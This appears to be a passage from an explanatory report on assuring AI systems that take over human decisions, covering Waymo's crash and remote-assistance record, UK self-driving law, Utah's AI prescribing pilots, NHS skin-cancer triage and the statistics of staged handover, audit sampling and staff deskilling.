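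Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm conclusion about how Waymo compares with human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at slightly more than 10 fatal crashes per billion miles, so human drivers would have had about three in the distance Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo had had none, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper limit of 11 per billion miles, about the same as the human rate. Showing that the rate is no higher than one per billion would take three billion miles without a fatal crash. The low rate of serious injuries makes a high death rate unlikely, but this evidence is indirect.

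Waymo says these figures do not establish that its cars are "safe enough". It makes that judgement in a safety case before releasing each version of the system, and later checks the judgement against the crash record.

A low overall crash rate can also hide a specific fault. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US road safety regulator began investigating in November 2026 whether the software fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. The recall filing reported no collisions, so those incidents would not have appeared in the crash table.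 An assurance case therefore needs evidence about each serious hazard as well as a low overall crash rate.

### What remote staff add to the argument

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the assistant wrongly answered "No". The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, as did five other vehicles. Nobody was hurt, but the human advice made the car less safe, because it had already stopped correctly by itself.

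All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from staff. The Austin incident shows that cars do not always do so. None of the companies would disclose how often staff help their cars, so outsiders cannot work out how many mistakes to expect. If a fleet asked for help 10,000 times a day and staff gave dangerous advice once in 1,000 requests, the cars would have to reject dangerous advice ten times a day.

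Remote staff have different jobs at different companies. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car braked but still hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, and delay matters much more for that job. Companies told the senator's office that their average one-way delays ranged from 100 to about 300 milliseconds. A car at 10 miles per hour travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

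Waymo's crash record therefore measures the combined performance of its cars and remote staff. It is the right evidence for the service as Waymo now runs it, but would be weaker evidence for the same cars with fewer remote staff or a slower connection.

An autonomous case also has to show that the car is safe if the connection fails. Several companies told the senator's office that their cars would pull over or otherwise stop. But stopping can create new hazards. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because they had trouble with the dead traffic lights. KPRC AM 950's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the road safety regulator told driverless taxi companies to keep their cars out of the way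 of emergency crews.

A power failure affects many cars at once, so their requests for help are not independent. If all 3,000 cars in a fleet requested help from 70 assistants at the same moment, and each request took one minute to handle, the last car would wait about 43 minutes. A safety case based on the number of requests on an average day would not account for this delay.

### What a driverless car's safety case must contain

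UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the manufacturer to produce a safety case, which an independent assessor then examines. The standard lists topics that the case must address, including sensors, software updates, maintenance and the behaviour of passengers and pedestrians, but it does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a design. The manufacturer must also choose measurements that would reveal a false claim once the cars are in use. For example, counting the school buses that a car passes illegally would test the claim that it stops for them.

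This flexibility suits a fast-changing technology, but it depends on an assessor who is willing and able to find gaps. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), written with partners for the British transport department, similarly recommended that developers of low-speed automated vehicles submit a safety case to the regulator, because no standard method of assurance existed to prescribe.

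Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the human role part of the legal approval. A vehicle counts as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor it in order to intervene immediately. The Act then distinguishes vehicles that have a *user-in-charge*, who is in the vehicle and can take over when it asks, from vehicles that do not need one. A car that the driver must supervise is outside both groups:

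| | Driver-supervised | Self-driving with a user-in-charge | Self-driving without a user-in-charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's job while the system drives | Watch the road and correct errors | Take over when the vehicle asks | None inside the vehicle, but a licensed operator oversees the journey |
| Who answers for the driving | Driver | The company responsible for the system | The company responsible for the system |
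| If the person does not respond | The car may crash | The vehicle must deal with the situation safely | The vehicle must be safe without a response |
| Main evidence about people | Drivers notice and correct errors in time | People can take over safely after a request | The operator can handle stopped vehicles and emergencies |

A manufacturer cannot rely on the user-in-charge to notice a driving error, because the law allows that person to stop watching the road. The safety argument for such a vehicle is therefore mostly the argument for an autonomous system, with an extra part about the handover. Preston and colleagues point out that a driver who has not been following events may struggle to take over. The vehicle has to give enough warning and keep driving safely until the person is ready, or stop safely if they never are.

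The crash record of a driver-supervised car measures how safe the car and driver are together. Suppose such cars travel 10 million miles and have two serious crashes, while drivers correct another 198 errors that would each have caused one. The recorded rate is 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, about the same as the human rate in Waymo's comparison. Without the drivers, it would have been 20 per million. The manufacturer could use the record to defend the supervised car, but to match that rate unsupervised, the car would have to make a hundredth as many of these errors. Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature still requires constant supervision, so a low crash rate among its customers would not show that the car could safely drive alone.

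## Hand work over in stages, and take it back when needed

An organisation that wants to hand a decision from a person, such as a driver or a doctor, to an AI needs evidence about the AI's own decisions before anyone's safety depends on them. In a *staged handover*, it collects that evidence by giving the AI more freedom in steps, with conditions for moving to the next step or back to an earlier one.

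Suppose the invented screening service wants its AI to clear the lowest-risk scans by itself. Its plan might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | Evidence for moving on | Trigger for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unseen | Radiologists work as before, and software records the AI's results without showing them | The AI meets the agreed error rate on local scans, including those of women with dense breast tissue | The AI fails to process too many scans |
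| Advising | A radiologist sees the AI's result and decides | Radiologists do at least as well with the AI as without it | They do worse, or follow wrong advice too often |
| Acting after approval | The AI proposes an all-clear, and a radiologist approves or rejects it | Few proposals are wrong, and radiologists catch most inserted errors | The catch rate falls below the figure in the assurance case |
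| Acting with later review | The AI sends the all-clear, and a radiologist reads the scan the next day | A long enough run without a serious error | A serious error, or a backlog of unread scans |
| Acting with sampled audit | The AI sends the all-clear, and a radiologist reads a sample | None, because the audit never stops | More errors in the sample than the agreed limit |

The largest jump in risk comes when the service stops requiring approval before results go out. If the AI proposes ten wrong all-clears a month and radiologists catch eight, two patients get a wrong result. If radiologists review the results only afterwards, all ten patients get a wrong result, even though the AI makes no more mistakes. The service can phone those patients the next day, so the harm may be small. But a doctor who reviews prescriptions the next day may find that the patient has already taken the drug.

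Approval records also understate the AI's errors, since managers see only the eight errors that radiologists caught. Records from when the AI's results were hidden are more reliable, because the results could not influence anyone. Even these records leave out cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed, which may take two years to appear.

An organisation does not have to reach the last stage. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and aviation, and concluded that more autonomy is not inherently better. They propose matching an AI's authority to the organisation's ability to support it, including its testing, oversight and staff skills, because too much authority creates risk and too little creates needless friction. They drew this idea from the interviews but did not test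 it.

### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI uses photographs of the face and a fixed set of clinical information, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

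The treatments are low-risk drugs that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the AI may not prescribe anything taken by mouth. It must also block or hand over patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. The state calls these rules hard stops. The short list of drugs limits the harm a wrong choice can do, but some hard stops depend on patients answering truthfully, since a photograph of a patient's face can't show, for example, whether she is pregnant.

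Published accounts of the stages differ:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| Later review | A physician reviews prescriptions daily, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly |
| Sampled audit | A physician reviews a sample weekly | Physicians review at least 10 percent monthly, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

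The state's version sets a performance standard as well as a number of cases. To leave the approval stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and miss no hard stops across hundreds of cases. After a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours, stop autonomous prescribing and have physicians review every prescription again.

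If the first 100 prescriptions were all correct, the 3/*n* rule would put the AI's error rate below about 3 percent. After 500 correct prescriptions, the limit would be 0.6 percent, which could still mean 60 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients. That risk may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but not for a drug that could kill a patient who shouldn't take it.

The AI can also move on if physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, since that meets the 95 percent standard, even though the true rate of disagreement could be about 10 percent. The rule about hard stops is stricter but may get little testing. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the AI stops all ten, it could still be missing up to 26 percent of such patients. Running 300 invented patients through the software, each with a reason to stop, would lower that limit to 1 percent if the AI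 stopped them all, without putting anyone at risk.

Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. This is encouraging, although automation bias may have raised the figure. The two physicians in the state's version provide a better check if each chooses a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

Every prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name, but when only a sample is audited, that physician will not have seen most of them. The physician could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) partly guards against this by forbidding Nolla Health from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

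### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Some results are available from Utah's earlier pilot. Since January 2026, for a $4 fee, patients have been able to ask an AI from the company Doctronic to renew an existing prescription for any of about 190 medicines. Under the plan described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, about 10 percent of prescriptions get a random safety review, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

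The pilot originally needed only 250 renewals in total before it could move on, so rare drugs could have advanced on the results of common ones. If 245 of the renewals were for blood pressure drugs and five were for a thyroid drug, the error rate for the thyroid drug could be as high as 45 percent even if no errors were found. Under the new rule, 250 error-free renewals in a group put an upper limit of 1.2 percent on that group's error rate, but collecting them takes longer. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September. Spread evenly over ten groups, that would be about 232 each, not quite enough for any group to move on.

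Early state data cover how often physicians agreed with the AI. It recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician, TechTarget reports. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* gives the physicians' verdicts, which for every 1,000 requests would work out as follows:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
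|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65, where the physician wanted more information |
| AI passed the request on | 193 | 87, where the physician thought it too cautious |

The 87 cautious decisions took extra time, but the state welcomed that caution in a new system. The other 65 matter more because, in a later stage, those prescriptions would go straight to a pharmacist. Some would have been harmless, since a physician who wants a blood test does not always find a problem. But a 91 percent agreement rate on renewals would not meet the 95 percent standard the state describes for Nolla Health.

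The physicians also judged each request from the information the AI had gathered. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found no evidence in Doctronic's public materials that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some medicines on the list need blood tests for safe use. If neither the AI nor the reviewer has access to a worrying result, they will agree on the wrong decision.

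Doctronic has since reported 97 percent agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But the company's reports to the state, which the Utah broadcaster KUER published in October, included 13 renewals with safety concerns where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests. The 13 renewals would be at least 2 percent of the completed requests if they all came from that group, or about 0.6 percent if they came from all the requests. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the figures.

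After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious harm, but outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). By then, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board had signed a letter of concern (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state has also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list. Physician review evidently found problems while someone could still correct them. The published results are a reason to keep physician approval for any medicine that needs a blood test, at least until the AI can see the result.

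### What an audit sample can detect

At an error rate of *p*, a random sample of *n* decisions contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 39 percent chance of containing an error, and a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance. Suppose Nolla Health treats 100 patients a week and a physician reviews ten of them. Reviewing 300 patients would take 30 weeks, and by then about 30 of the 3,000 people treated would have had a wrong prescription.

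The reviewer also has to recognise the error. A reviewer who spots 60 percent of errors has only an 84 percent chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300.

A single error is not necessarily a reason to take work back, since a service that accepts a 1 percent error rate should expect three in every 300 cases. The service has to decide how many are too many:

| True error rate | Chance of five or more errors in 300 | Chance of seven or more errors in 300 |
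|---|---|---|
| 1%, as agreed | 18% | 3% |
| 2% | 72% | 39% |
| 3% | 95% | 80% |

With a trigger of seven errors, the service would rarely take work back needlessly, but it would miss a doubling of the error rate in about six samples out of ten. With a trigger of five, it would detect more real problems but have a false alarm in nearly one sample in five. The lower trigger makes sense if a false alarm only means reviewing another 300 cases, and the higher one if it means closing a clinic. A single error that could kill someone should be enough for the service to take the work back.

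*Risk-weighted sampling* finds more errors for the same effort by checking risky decisions more often. Suppose an AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a month. It is wrong on 6 percent of the 1,000 renewals for drugs that need blood tests and on 0.5 percent of the other 9,000. A physician who checks 300 renewals at random should find about three errors. One who checks 200 of the risky renewals and 100 of the others should find 12 or 13.

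The weighted sample has an error rate of about 4 percent, while the true rate for all renewals is about 1 percent. The physician can correct for this by counting each risky renewal in the sample as five and each of the others as 90. The estimate for ordinary renewals is then unstable, because a single error among them counts as 90. If the service uses the AI's own score to identify risky renewals, the AI's most confident mistakes will get the least checking, so some of the sample should always be chosen at random.

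### Taking dermatologists out of part of a pathway

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has removed doctors from some skin-cancer decisions. When a family doctor urgently refers someone with a suspicious mole, a healthcare worker can photograph it through a magnifying lens, and an AI called DERM, from the company Skin Analytics, classifies the image. Patients whose moles DERM classifies as harmless can leave the urgent pathway, and dermatologists assess the rest. At first, dermatologists also reviewed the images classified as harmless, but some hospitals later dropped this second reading.

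In May 2025 NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, said hospitals could use DERM for three years while they collected more evidence. The recommendation applies to adults, and moles DERM is not designed for, such as those under a nail, go to a dermatologist. NICE also asked for better evidence on black and brown skin.

The evidence review for NICE put DERM's sensitivity for skin cancer at 96.1 percent and its specificity at 65.4 percent. Suppose 600 of 10,000 referred moles are cancerous. DERM would miss about 23 of those and clear about 6,150 harmless ones, so roughly one in 265 cleared moles would be cancerous. If dermatologists reread all the cleared images and caught half the missed cancers, they would read over 500 images for each cancer they found.

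That time could go to patients with more worrying moles, which is a strong argument for dropping the second reading. Its strength depends on which cancers DERM misses. Basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, rarely spreads, but a delay in treating melanoma can be fatal. Once nobody rereads the images, the hospital learns about a missed cancer only if the patient comes back, and the patient may go to another hospital instead. The hospital should check cancer registries for patients it has discharged and keep rereading a random sample of images.

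### Changes that restart a stage

Evidence from earlier stages applies to the AI, patients and working conditions at the time, and may not hold if these change. Utah recognises part of this problem. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, lists checks for "model drift", a gradual change in performance, among its ideas for long-term regulation. Nolla Health's agreement also requires signed approval from all parties for any change to its proposal and safety protocol.

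A change need not send everything back to the beginning. A service could match the return to what has changed:

| Change | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| New version of the AI | Run it unseen beside the old version |
| New drug on the treatment list | Require approval for that drug only |
| New camera or scanner | Run the AI unseen on its images |
| Patients from a group with little past data | Require approval for that group |
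| More cases per reviewer | Measure the catch rate again |

Frequent updates make it difficult to hand work over in stages. If Nolla Health treated 100 patients a week, updated its AI every month, and needed 500 reviewed prescriptions for each new version, it would never finish reviewing one version before releasing the next. It could save time by running old cases through both versions and having physicians review only those where the answers differ. If the versions disagreed on 2 percent of 10,000 old cases, physicians would have 200 to read.

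This comparison cannot reveal errors that both versions make. It also works better for photographs than for conversations, because a new version might ask a patient different questions and get different answers. The company should still have physicians approve some live cases before it relies on the new version.

### Who takes the work back?

Moving back a stage works only if people can still do the job. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for loss of skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.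 They measured the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

| | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, examination without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, examination with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to point out growths and searched less carefully without it.

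Other explanations are possible, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may have differed too. Even with AI, detection was lower after its introduction than before, which suggests that something besides loss of skill changed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they could develop a habit of relying on AI within weeks. The study is a good reason to test for loss of skill, but not to assume that every profession will lose a fifth of its ability.

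Different skills may fade at different rates. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their manual control had held up fairly well, but many struggled with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Practice for a fallback should therefore include working out what is wrong as well as carrying out the routine task. New staff need separate attention, because they may never have learned to work without the AI. Bosch and colleagues found a similar concern about junior software engineers in the literature they reviewed.

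A plan that falls back on people should be based on their current accuracy without AI. Suppose the screening service's radiologists used to find 85 percent of diseased scans unaided, and their detection fell by the same proportion as in the Polish study. They would now find about 67 percent. In a month without the AI, a radiologist reading alone would miss about 27 of 83 diseased scans instead of 12. If the AI's fault was minor, taking the work back could then harm more patients than leaving the AI in place.

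If regular practice without AI did not keep the radiologists accurate enough, the service would need another fallback, such as the previous version of the AI or an agreement with a neighbouring hospital.

The physicians who oversee Utah's pilots may keep their skills by treating other patients, but there may not be enough of them to take the work back. Suppose Nolla Health grew to 1,000 patients a week and each review took five minutes. Auditing 10 percent would take one physician about eight hours a week. If a serious event then meant that two physicians had to review every prescription, the reviews would take about 167 physician-hours a week. Nolla Health could stop accepting new patients until it caught up, since most people with mild acne can wait. The screening service could not close for months without delaying cancer diagnoses, so it has to keep enough trained radiologists available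 even in years when it doesn't need them.
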